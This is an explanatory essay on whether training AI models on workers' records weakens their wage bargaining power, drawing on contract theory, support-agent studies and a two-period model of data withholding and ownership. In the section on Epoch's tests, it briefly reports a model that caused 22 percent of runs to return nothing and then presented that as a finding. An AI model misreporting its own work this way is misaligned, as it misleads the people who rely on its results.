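# Whether Codifying Expertise into Model Weights Strips Human Workers of Organizational Leverage

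## Why hard-to-replace knowledge gives workers leverage

Codification turns a person's know-how into a form that others can store, copy and use without that person. Firms have long done this with recipes, manuals, checklists and software, and they now also do it by training artificial intelligence (AI) models on records of work, such as support chats, code changes and case notes. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and whoever holds the weights can copy them like any other file.

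Employees hold much of the knowledge a firm needs. An employee who can leave with that knowledge has leverage over the firm's decisions and her own pay, because the firm would lose something if she refused to cooperate or left. If the firm has a working copy of her knowledge in a model's weights, it may lose much less. How much less depends on where her leverage came from. Economists explained much of this between the 1970s and 1990, in arguments about printing presses, peach orchards and yachts.

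### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave his best-known formula for it: "we can know more than we can tell". His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist, who can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of balancing is entirely wrong. Recognizing a face is similar. Polanyi noted that the British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was still only one clue among others. He also found tacit knowledge in paid work. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until she has learned to apply it at the bedside.

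Polanyi thought such knowledge could be partly analyzed. Motion studies, in which observers break a skilled movement into its parts, can identify some of what a worker does, and trainers can use the results. But he held that these studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every part must still discover the knack of combining them. His claim is about what one person can tell another. Whether a machine can learn the knack from records of the performance, without being told, is a separate, empirical question.

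Know-how that is hard to transfer can be expensive for a firm. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) cites a case from Polanyi in which a new machine for blowing light bulbs, imported into Hungary, failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. The Hungarians lacked people who knew how to work it. The same problem occurs in milder form wherever people learn a job by doing it. *Understanding the Employment Relation* (Williamson, Wachter and Harris, 1975) argues that in such jobs a qualified newcomer is not the equal of the person already there.

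### Contracts with gaps, and hold-up

A firm cannot settle all this in advance by writing down each employee's duties and pay, because employment contracts are incomplete, meaning they cannot specify what each side must do in every situation. A maintenance technician's contract can fix her hours and salary, but it is unlikely to specify which machine she should repair first on a night when two fail, or how much of what she has noticed about them she should pass on to a colleague. Williamson gave several reasons for such gaps in long-term contracts: nobody foresees every contingency, the right response to many of them becomes clear only once they happen, and the parties may then disagree about what happened, each with a motive to misrepresent it.

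Gaps in a contract do little harm while both sides can walk away without losing anything. Once one side has committed itself, the other can use that dependence to demand a larger share of the gains, which economists call hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press owner who installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so the publisher can plead hard times and push the price down by almost $2,000 a day. The owner can also demand more by alleging breakdowns, because a newspaper suffers immediately without a press. Neither side needs a monopoly at the outset for this to happen. Many press owners may have competed for the work,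 but after installation, as Williamson described the same change, the buyer and seller can deal only with each other.

Training creates the same risk. Once a firm has paid to train someone on its own systems, that employee may immediately demand higher wages. An employee who spends years learning systems that no other firm uses may face a pay cut, because those skills are worth little elsewhere. Klein and colleagues criticized the economist Gary Becker's earlier account of job-specific skills for missing that both sides face this risk.

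A newspaper that depends on someone else's printing press can buy the press, but a firm cannot buy an employee. Economists call an asset alienable if its holder can part with it and transfer it to someone else. Presses and client lists are alienable, but a person's skills and knowledge, her human capital, normally are not. Klein and colleagues traced this difference to the laws against slavery, which leave firms to rely on explicit or informal contracts. A firm can rent an employee's know-how only for as long as she agrees to keep working there. Williamson described how firms therefore negotiate long contracts, defer part of the reward, and attach penalties to leaving.

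He also thought that a firm that could not keep bargaining with its specially skilled employees from turning hostile would presumably make their jobs more standard, so that the people already in them would have little advantage over outsiders. It would do this even if that meant giving up its cheapest method of production. The motive for codifying expertise is therefore much older than the technology, and it does not depend on the codified version being better or cheaper than the person.

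### Ownership and fallbacks

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) pointed out that the hold-up argument did not explain why a self-interested supplier who exploits his customer would behave any better as an employee after the customer bought his company. They argued that buying a company transfers residual control rights, the rights to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract makes no provision. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then discovers that a second run would be profitable. The owner of the press decides whether to print it. The publisher and the printer will probably reach a deal, since both can profit, but whoever owns the press can hold out for a larger share.

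What each side can hold out for depends on its fallback, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Ownership determines these fallbacks, which affect who invests. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates this with the example of a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon, will pay for, and only on this yacht. The chef's service is then worth 240 to the tycoon. It also requires a skipper, but many skippers could do the job. Nobody can write a long-term contract, so the parties bargain after the chef has paid for his training.

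If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef later needs only the tycoon's agreement. They split the gain of 240 equally, so the chef gets 120, which is more than the 100 his training costs. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the tycoon and the skipper. A three-way split would leave him 80, so he doesn't train, although training would have made the group as a whole 140 better off. The skipper has the same skill in both cases, but he can claim a third of the gain only if he owns the yacht. Otherwise he can claim none of it, because the others can hire another skipper.

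In Hart and Moore's account, an owner's one real power is to exclude people from the asset. That gives the owner indirect power over anyone who needs the asset to be productive, since employees who must bargain later for access have reason to act in the owner's interest now. The argument requires a nonhuman asset. Hart and Moore wrote that a boss gets no direct control over workers' human capital "in the absence of slavery". An insurance company's client list is one of their examples of an asset, and a file of model weights resembles that list more than it resembles a skill, because its holder can lock other people out of it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) builds on this point, treating AI as a means of making local knowledge transferable.

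Client lists also supply some evidence for the theory. Independent insurance agents in the United States own their lists, while employed agents do not. Grossman and Hart predicted that agents would own the list where their own effort decides whether clients renew. Around 1980, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where renewals come up often, but only about 12 percent in life insurance, where policies run much longer. The fit is suggestive, though the economist Howard Marvel had explained part of the pattern by who pays for advertising. Holmstrom (1999) objected in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains only why individuals own assets, whereas companies own most of the equipment and data that people work with. That objection does not undermine the link from ownership to fallbacks,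 which is what matters for a worker's leverage.

### A technician and a firm

Suppose a technician and a firm produce 100 together and nothing apart, and they split the gains from agreeing equally. Each gets 50. If the firm finds a way to get 60 without her, agreement adds only 40. The firm then gets 60 plus half of the 40, or 80, and she gets 20, even though she is as skilled as before and the pair still produce 100. If instead the firm has no fallback and she has an offer worth 30 elsewhere, agreement adds 70, and she gets 30 plus half of the 70, or 65.

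| Firm's fallback | Technician's fallback | Gain from agreeing | Firm gets | Technician gets | Technician's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 5 |

If *t* is her fallback and *f* is the firm's, her pay is *t* + (100 − *t* − *f*)/2, which simplifies to 50 + (*t* − *f*)/2. Her pay falls by half a unit for each extra unit the firm can get without her and rises by half a unit for each extra unit she can get elsewhere. If the fallbacks total more than 100, she and the firm do better apart.

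The last column shows her rent, which is what she gains from the job beyond the value of her next best alternative. She would lose this by quitting, and with an equal split the firm would lose the same amount. Between the bottom two rows, the firm's fallback rises from 0 to 60. Her pay falls by a little under half, from 65 to 35, while the firm's loss if she quits falls from 35 to 5. If she threatened to resign over a safety shortcut, her influence on that decision would have shrunk far more than her salary. Pay figures don't capture the value of such influence. Williamson observed that employees who deal with a trading partner for years may refuse to exploit the letter of a contract against its spirit, and that such refusals can check their own organization's opportunism.

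The equal split is an assumption. Hart and Moore used a more general rule, the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they add across every order in which the parties could join. With two parties, it gives the same numbers as the table. For their simplest cases, they needed only the weaker condition that a person's share falls as the number of people whose agreement they need rises.

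The formula also separates two things that people tend to confuse when they call someone valuable. A low *f* means that the firm cannot easily do without the worker, and a high *t* means that other employers want her. Williamson pointed out that artists, athletes and researchers may have unique skills but could mostly change employers without losing much productivity. By contrast, a plant would run much worse without someone who knows its quirks, but no other employer would pay for that knowledge.

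### Three sources of leverage

The technician has leverage because she is hard to replace, while the insurance agent's leverage comes from a legal right. When the company develops a new product, it cannot approach the clients on his list without his permission, and that would be true even if its own staff knew every client as well as he does. The skipper who owns the yacht also has leverage from a legal right, in this case ownership.

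Workers can also get leverage by acting together, even if they have no rare knowledge and own no assets. Klein and colleagues imagined a peach crop worth $400,000, ripe for harvest, on which the grower has already spent $300,000. Picking should cost $45,000 and transport $5,000. If the pickers form a union and can keep other pickers out, they can demand $390,000, which leaves the grower $5,000 after transport. The union gives them this leverage because the grower could replace any one picker in a morning but not all of them in the week the fruit ripens. They can gain this way only once, since no grower would invest in another crop on those terms. Klein and colleagues also argued that unions can protect workers who have built up skills that only one firm can use, because a credible threat to strike makes it costlier for the firm to break its promises to them.

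Knowledge gives workers leverage only when it is both scarce and needed. A skilled hired skipper has no bargaining power in a harbor full of skippers. The last person who understands an old payroll program has a good deal of power until the firm retires the program. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the labor economist David Autor (2026) tests for leverage by asking whether we would be missed if we decided not to go to work today. He cites ride-hailing as a case where technology removes the expertise while the labor may remain. The service still needs drivers, but a driver who has memorized the streets no longer has much advantage over one who has not.

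Training a model on work records most directly weakens the technician's kind of leverage, because it raises what the firm can get without her. It does not take away the agent's ownership of his list or dissolve a union, though a strike hurts a firm less if the firm can keep running through it. The effect of codification therefore depends on which of the three sources a worker's leverage comes from. It also depends on the worker, since the technician has something to lose here and the hired skipper does not. The effect may not last, because a copy made today contains at most what the technician knows today, and the machines she looks after will change.

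## How expertise is captured in model weights, and what is left out

Firms had several ways to capture workers' know-how before they could train models on it. Most required someone to put the know-how into words or numbers, which Polanyi thought nobody could do completely.

### Stopwatches, tapes and interviews

In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor recalls the best-known attempt to capture workers' expertise, which she regards as a grab for power. Early in the twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks onto American factory floors to time and record every stage of every job. He believed factory workers had a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge", and he wanted managers to analyze it and write it down. Managers could then tell each worker what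 to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers hated losing their discretion, and strikes broke out.

After the Second World War, engineers at General Electric and elsewhere built machine tools that could copy a machinist's movements without anyone describing them. The machinist cut the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the tool's motions on magnetic tape, then the machine played back the tape to cut the part again. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble examined why this "record-playback" method lost out to numerical control, in which a programmer codes the tool's path from a drawing. He argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved planning off the shop floor and into offices they controlled, and that cost and precision did not decide the outcome. With record-playback, managers still needed a skilled machinist to make the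 tape for every new part.

Numerical control also had technical advantages, which critics of Noble's account give more weight. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the early development, wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that a machinist could hardly cut by hand, so recording a machinist's movements was not a practical way to make them. Recordings also reproduced the machinist's mistakes. Noble found that numerical control often failed to give managers the control they had hoped for, because shops still needed experienced operators to step in when a programmed cut went wrong. His history is therefore stronger evidence that managers sought this control than that they gained it.

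Software developers later built "expert systems" from interviews with specialists. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes these 1980s systems as sets of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. They helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but had limited commercial success. An interviewer can collect only the rules that an expert can state.

### From work records to weights

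Training a model on work records is closer to record-playback than to interviewing experts, because it starts from the work as performed. Unlike a tape, which could only reproduce one part, a trained model can respond to situations missing from its records.

Capturing expertise in model weights begins with records of people's work. Contact centers keep calls and chats, hospitals keep clinical notes, and monitoring software on office computers logs keystrokes and mouse movements or takes screenshots. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90 percent of US firms said they monitored workers in some way and 55 percent said they monitored the content of workers' communications. Three-quarters of the firms collected data through monitoring tools, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out. Firms have mostly used such records for supervision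 and evaluation, so the survey shows how much potential training data exists, but not how many firms train models on it.

Developers then select and label the records. A model that imitated every support agent equally would perform like an average one, so they label each chat with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They may also mark top performers' chats so that those count for more.

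Training usually starts from a general-purpose language model, which has already learned to predict the next word in vast quantities of text. The developer then trains it further on the firm's own records, which is called fine-tuning. The model receives a conversation up to a certain point and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. The training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the agent's actual reply more probable, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

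Suppose the records contain 100 vague complaints. Top performers handled 20 of them and replied with a question 15 times, while their colleagues handled 80 and asked a question 20 times. A model that learned from all the chats equally would ask a question 35 percent of the time. If each chat from a top performer counted four times, the figure would rise to 50 percent, or 80 out of 160. A real model also uses the details of each complaint, so it can learn when good agents ask questions as well as how often.

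A model can learn tacit knowledge by imitation if the record shows both the situation and the expert's response, and the two are regularly connected. The record need not include the expert's reasons. For example, a model can learn to ask before it suggests, even if nobody has written that rule down and the best human agents don't know they follow it. Once training ends, the firm can run copies of the model in every office and on every shift, while a top agent can coach only a few colleagues at a time.

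Firms can also give a model expertise without changing its weights. They can write instructions into the prompt, which is the text the model receives with each request, or have software fetch relevant passages from stored documents. An employee can correct these by rewriting or deleting a page in a minute, while correcting something in the weights usually requires more training. But prompts and documents contain only the expertise that someone has managed to write down.

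The investment firm Bridgewater Associates wanted models to pick out news and financial documents that might bear on its investment decisions, O'Connor writes in The Straits Times. Versions of three leading general-purpose models were right only about half the time, and better prompts did not help. The firm then used its own experts and data to fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model, which was right about 85 percent of the time. This is one firm's result on one task, but it fits Polanyi's account well, because the experts could evidently make the judgment more reliably than they could explain it.

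Bridgewater needed its experts to take part, and so did Ford, which rehired veteran engineers to improve automated quality systems that had performed poorly. A firm can collect chats without asking anyone, but it may need an expert's cooperation to capture judgments that her ordinary work does not record.

### What support agents gained from a model of their best colleagues

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that this kind of transfer works on the job. It covers 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a Fortune 500 software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Sessions averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

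An outside AI firm fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 language model on past conversations labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to those handled by top performers. The tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, so it combined fine-tuning with document retrieval. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore. On average, they followed 38 percent.

The company introduced the tool mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people could train new users, and the budget was limited, so members of the same team got access at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each agent's change in performance with that of agents who did not have the tool in the same month, adjusting for experience. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but an earlier pilot that randomly gave the tool to about half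 of some 50 workers produced similar results.

| Agents | Change in issues resolved per hour | Quality of service |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15 percent) | Little change |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36 percent) | Better |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change | Slightly worse |
| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 | Better |
| More than a year in the job | No effect | Slightly worse |

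New agents with the tool reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a level that took agents without it eight to ten months. The company can now replace an experienced agent much sooner, so it loses less when she leaves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked for signs that novices were picking up the habits of the best agents. They converted the chats into numbers that represent meaning and scored their similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning). The similarity between the most and least skilled agents was about 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it. Even a top agent's own chats from before and after she got the tool had a similarity of only 0.67, so the least skilled agents closed about half of the gap that one could reasonably expect them to close. Their writing also changed more than that of the top agents. The evidence is only suggestive, because changes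 in what customers ask about can also change how agents write.

Some of the benefit remained when the tool was down. In outages soon after agents received the tool, they were barely faster than before they had it. After three months of use, they handled chats noticeably faster even during an outage. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had often ignored them did not. Outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and they cover only the length of chats, not whether agents solved the problem. Still, they suggest that some agents had learned from the tool, although workers who rely on AI can also lose skills.

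It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the top performers' know-how. The tool also helped agents find documents and made their English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, and a novice would benefit from both even if the tool had learned nothing from the best agents. A cleaner test would compare it with a version trained without the top performers' chats. Top agents themselves came to follow the suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though their service quality fell slightly. They may therefore contribute fewer original solutions to future training, though the tool showed no sign of getting worse during the study.

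A later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a similar pattern with a newer system than GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and is far less capable than today's models. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba randomly gave some of its after-sales agents an assistant built in 2023 from its Qwen models and trained on service chats and order details. Agents with access worked faster and got better ratings. The gains in ratings were again larger for weaker agents, while ratings for the top fifth fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem. When the top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat and answered more slowly, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that already worked.

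Across all agents, the assistant did not significantly change how many customers returned with the same issue within three days. It improved the speed and manner of the service more than the solutions. However, Alibaba's procedures for refunds and returns are fairly standardized, so expert agents may have known little extra about solutions that the model could learn. Expertise can matter more in technical support, where the agent has to find the fault.

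### What never reaches the record

A model trained on work records cannot learn about factors that influenced an expert's decision but left no trace in those records. If a maintenance technician replaces a bearing because the machine sounded wrong, but logs only "replaced bearing", the model may learn that bearings need replacing but not what a failing one sounds like. More logs of the same kind would not help, but audio recordings might, so some of these gaps will close as firms record more.

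Recording more of an expert's work does not necessarily reveal what the expert was trying to do. In *Automation's appetite for human traces*, Oderinwale argues that a useful record needs enough context to be meaningful, but not so many keystrokes that they obscure it, and that a person or a model must then infer the intention behind each action. Her example is an engineer whose program for finding new apartment listings stops returning results but shows no error message. The code is fine, but the website has blocked the program for making too many requests. A model trained only on code might try one repair after another, while a model trained on how experts investigate such failures could infer that the program should space out its requests. Asking the engineer to explain herself would help only in part, since experts' explanations of their own judgment are incomplete reconstructions.

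Rare cases pose a different problem, because the record may be good but too small. In the software company's support chats, the tool shortened conversations about the most common topics, which agents already handled well, by about 10 percent. The reduction was largest, at 14 percent, for moderately rare topics, which an individual agent seldom met but which came up often enough across the company for the model to learn from them. For the rarest topics, it was 11 percent. When the tool had too little training data on a topic, it offered no suggestion. Pooling many workers' records can therefore give a model more examples of an unusual problem than any one worker has seen, but this does not help with problems that hardly anyone has met.

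Relationships are even harder to copy. A model can learn to write to a client as his adviser does, but the client may trust only the adviser. In Cullen and colleagues' survey of 1,039 US workers, more than 80 percent said they had expertise in dealing with clients that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. These are workers' own estimates, and recordings might capture some of what the documents lack. Many jobs also include a lot of work that computers don't record. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) considers the newest model from the AI company Anthropic close to expert level at much computer work, but he points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

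Finally, knowledge changes after a model is trained. Managers at the software company met weekly with each agent, and might pass on the fix for a new bug or explain a change in tax rules. A model trained the week before would include neither. Letting the model look up documents helps, because an employee can add a page the same day, but somebody must first notice the change and work out what it means. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their results come from a company with a fairly stable product, and that a model might spread outdated practices where conditions change quickly.

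### How far general models get without a firm's records

Much better models might make a firm's own records less necessary. The research group Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the standard they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models in October 2026 met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a human had submitted it.

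Many of the failures were errors of judgment. One model limited the length of answers in a pilot experiment so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Another received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. They were already good enough at basic chart-making that Epoch dropped it from the test and partly automated it.

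A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another round with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a top benchmark score still did not guarantee that a model could do this work acceptably.

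Epoch tested general-purpose models, not models fine-tuned on years of its staff's drafts and corrections. Its results therefore show how much firm-specific judgment the best public models still lacked in late 2026, but not how much a firm could capture by training a model on its own records. Bridgewater's experience suggests that such training can close a large part of the gap, at least where experts can mark answers as right or wrong. Research planning provides fewer clear answers to train on.

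### Knowledge in systems or in people

A firm that trains and uses AI also has to learn how to do it well. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measure firms' investment in AI by the number of AI-skilled people they employ. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. Babina and her colleagues find that the gains come from AI-skilled jobs that build organization capital, meaning durable, firm-specific knowledge that comes from learning by doing and makes production more efficient. They measure this capital from workers' job descriptions.

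Where that knowledge ends up affects who has leverage. If it sits in trained models, cleaned-up data and written procedures, the firm keeps it when the people who built them leave. But it may instead sit with the engineer who knows which records are unreliable and why the last version of the model failed. The firm would then depend less on its support agents and more on a smaller group of AI staff, who could bargain much as the agents once did. Tracking productivity after AI staff leave would test this better than job descriptions, which show what firms hired people to do but not where the resulting knowledge is stored.

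The outages at the software company suggest that both answers can be partly right. Some of the know-how was in the model, and some had passed through the model to the agents who used it. The effect on a top agent is much the same either way, because the model or a colleague who has learned from it can now do part of what used to require her.

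## How a trained model changes the wage bargain

Once a firm can do part of an expert's work without her, it can pay her less even if she goes on doing all of it. Cullen and colleagues formalized this in a September 2025 draft. Their theory extends the older economics of contracts and fallbacks to include an AI system that learns from the workers it may later compete with. Their March 2026 draft reaches the same conclusions about withholding and collective bargaining, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*.

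### Two periods and no promises

In the theory, one firm employs several workers over two periods, which stand for the present and the future. At the start of each period, the firm bargains separately with each worker over her wage. Each worker then decides how much of her knowledge to put into her work, where the firm's systems record it. The theory measures knowledge by what it produces, so a worker with a skill of 100 produces 100 if she contributes everything and 60 if she holds back 40. Between periods, the firm trains an AI on the first period's records.

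The contract cannot specify how much knowledge a skilled worker must contribute, because the firm doesn't know what she knows until it has watched her work. She therefore gets the agreed wage however much she shows. The two sides also cannot commit to a future wage, because the firm cannot guarantee her a job for life and she cannot promise to stay. They therefore bargain again in the second period, after the AI has learned.

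Without AI, neither gap causes harm. What she reveals today doesn't affect what she can ask for tomorrow, so she has no reason to hold anything back. In each period she receives a fixed share of the gain from agreeing. Economists call this share her bargaining weight. With a skill of 100 and a weight of one half, she earns 50 in both periods, as the technician did when neither she nor her firm had a fallback.

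The AI changes the second negotiation. Let Q be its quality, meaning what the firm can get out of the position if the worker is not there. Cullen and colleagues allow two readings of this: the AI may do the job alone, or it may help an unskilled worker to do it. (On the second reading the firm has to pay the unskilled worker, so Q should count only what remains after his wages.) Q is now the firm's fallback, and her wage is a share of what she adds to it:

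second-period wage = bargaining weight × (worker's skill − Q), but never less than zero

| AI quality (Q) | Output of the position | Worker's wage | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The second row matches the technician's case once her firm could get 60 without her. Output is the same as without AI, the worker still does the whole job, and the AI may never handle any cases, so figures on output or employment would show no effect. The AI adds to the firm's output only when Q passes 100, and by then the worker's wage is zero. In the theory, she stays in the job at that wage because she has nowhere else to go, but it is more realistic to read that as losing the job.

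Less skilled workers fare no better. Someone with a skill of 70 also loses 30, so her wage falls from 35 to 5. A novice with a skill of 50 could produce 60 with the AI's help, but so could any replacement, so her wage falls to zero. The least skilled support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had the largest productivity gains from the tool, but a worker's productivity can rise without improving her bargaining position if the gain comes from a tool the firm can give to her replacement.

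### Payment in advance

A worker who expects the lower wage can try to make up the difference in the first negotiation. Suppose she is the firm's only worker, cannot hide what she knows, and cares equally about both periods. If she turns down the job in the first period, the firm gets no records and her second-period wage will be 50 instead of 20, so she can demand the missing 30 in the first period. Under Cullen and colleagues' equations, she then earns 80 in the first period and 20 in the second, the same total she would have earned without AI.

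Colleagues weaken a worker's bargaining position. Take three workers with a skill of 100, whose records each add 20 to Q. If one of them turns down the first-period job, Q still reaches 40 and her later wage is 30. If she accepts, her later wage is 20, so she needs only 10 in the first period to make up the difference. She can also claim half of what the firm will save by using her records to pay each of her two colleagues 10 less, so part of her pay is in effect a reward for weakening their position. Her first-period wage comes to 70, and her total to 90.

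If the three sets of records duplicate one another, so that any one of them would bring Q to 60, the firm will have its AI whether or not she takes the job, and she can't charge extra for her records. She earns 50 in the first period and 20 in the second, so her total drops from 100 to 70. At the other extreme, Cullen and colleagues point out that a worker whose records are crucial to an AI that raises many other people's output might gain more in the first period than she loses in the second. In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) expect wages to follow a similar pattern for a different reason, rising while a system learns and then falling for the workers who remain.

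All of this requires the worker to know, when she negotiates, what her records will be used for, but often the firm has already had them for years. A support agent whose employer recorded her calls for quality control never had the chance to charge for them as training data, so the formula applies to her without an advance payment to offset its effect.

### Why workers hold back

Once the first-period wage is settled, showing more knowledge can raise Q and lower the worker's next wage, but it cannot raise her current one. She therefore weighs the future pay she would protect by hiding something against the trouble of hiding it. With three workers whose records each add up to 20 to Q, every unit of knowledge she reveals adds 0.2 to Q and takes 0.1 off her later wage. She will hide any unit if the trouble of hiding it is equivalent to losing less than 0.1 in wages. If the second period stands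 for the rest of her career and so counts for more than the first, she will accept more trouble.

The theory assumes that hiding expertise generally takes effort. A worker may have to write vaguer notes, keep conversations off recorded channels or do some of her work where no software records it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) identifies a further disadvantage of hiding, which could grow quickly. Where people work through an AI assistant, keeping their know-how from it may mean giving up the tool. An engineer who stops using the coding assistant protects her methods but immediately falls behind her colleagues.

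How much she hides also depends on what her colleagues do. Cullen and colleagues assume that workers' records are substitutes, so hers add less when others have already supplied more. If her colleagues have taught the AI most of what it needs, holding back takes effort and protects very little. People are therefore more likely to reveal what they know when others do.

This can lead workers in the same workplace either all to record their work fully or all to hide it. Suppose that three workers' records duplicate one another and that hiding everything costs each of them 5. If two record their work fully, Q will be 60 whatever the third does, so she gains nothing by hiding hers and records it too. If the other two hide theirs, recording fully would cut her later wage from 50 to 20, a loss of 30, so she spends the 5 to hide hers. Either pattern can last once established, but the second can collapse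 if a single worker doesn't know or care what the firm is doing with the records, since her records alone bring Q to 60.

The motive to hold back is not specific to this theory. In *Incentives for Digital Twins*, Wu and Sundararajan (2025) study workers who can invest in training an AI copy of their own way of working. These workers also give up some improvement in the copy's quality to preserve their power to bargain over wages.

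### When the firm loses as well

Withholding knowledge can leave both workers and the firm worse off than if the AI had never existed. Cullen and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which workers can hide everything at no cost, each worker's records always improve the AI somewhat, and the AI never becomes better than the workers. Everyone then contributes nothing in the first period. In the theory, output equals the knowledge workers contribute, so the firm produces nothing, and wages and profits are both zero. The AI has also learned nothing, so the worker and the firm get 50 each in the second period. Each ends up with 50 over the two periods, instead of the 100 each would have had without AI.

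No real workplace would go that far, but the mechanism also works in milder forms. If a worker performs below her ability so that the firm cannot copy her best work, current output falls, and the AI may never become good enough to make up for the loss.

Gans and Landry dispute the link between hiding knowledge and producing less. Many workers would hide what they know by talking off the record or writing thinner documentation, and neither has to reduce output. This changes the extreme case. If workers can keep producing 100 while leaving no usable trace, each side gets 50 in every period, and the firm forgoes only what the AI would have brought it. With a Q of 60, that gain would have been money taken from the workers, while with a Q of 120, some of it would have been new output.

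So the prediction that everyone loses holds for only some kinds of hiding. A support agent who solves a hard case by phone instead of in the recorded chat has served the customer just as well. But if she doesn't write down the solution, the agent on the next shift may spend an hour finding it again, and output falls. Thin documentation probably falls between the two, since both the AI and other people use the documents.

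Where withholding is severe, a firm could gain by promising not to train on its workers' records. In the extreme case, the firm's total would double from 50 to 100 if workers believed the promise. But they would then work openly and leave full records, and the firm could earn an extra 30 on each position in the second period by breaking its word, so someone would need to enforce the promise.

### Who can switch off the AI

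Ownership rules affect what the firm has left when negotiations fail. Suppose again that the firm employs three workers, each with a skill of 100, who have all recorded their work fully and whose records duplicate one another.

Under firm ownership, the company keeps everyone's records whatever happens, and each worker gets 20 when Q is 60. A ban on using workplace monitoring data for AI would restore the wage of 50, but it would also prevent any gain from an AI that was better than the workers.

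Individual ownership gives each worker the right to decide whether the firm may use her records in the second period, and at what price. It was the most popular of the three policies Cullen and colleagues described to workers in a survey. It removes the reason to hide, since the firm can no longer use a worker's records against her if the two fail to agree. But the firm can still use her colleagues' records. If she withdraws hers, Q remains 60, agreement with her is still worth only 40, and her wage is still 20. Each colleague faces the same problem. Even a worker with enough bargaining strength to claim the whole gain from agreeing would see her wage fall from 100 to 40.

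Cullen and colleagues call this a competition externality, meaning that each worker's decision to supply data harms the others, and she has no reason to take that harm into account. They assume at least three workers in their proof. With only two, the firm would have another reason to hire the second worker in the first period, because a second set of records would end the first worker's monopoly.

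Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as one union over both their wages and their records. If the talks fail, the firm has no workers and no AI, so its fallback is zero. The union therefore gets half of the firm's output. When Q is 60, that is 150 out of 300, or 50 for each worker. When Q is 120, output rises to 360 and each worker gets 60.

| Rule | What the firm can use if talks fail | Wage at Q = 60 | Wage at Q = 120 |
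|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, or a ban on training | Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Firm ownership | All the records | 20 | 0 |
| Individual ownership | The other workers' records | 20 | 0 |
| Collective ownership | Nothing | 50 | 60 |

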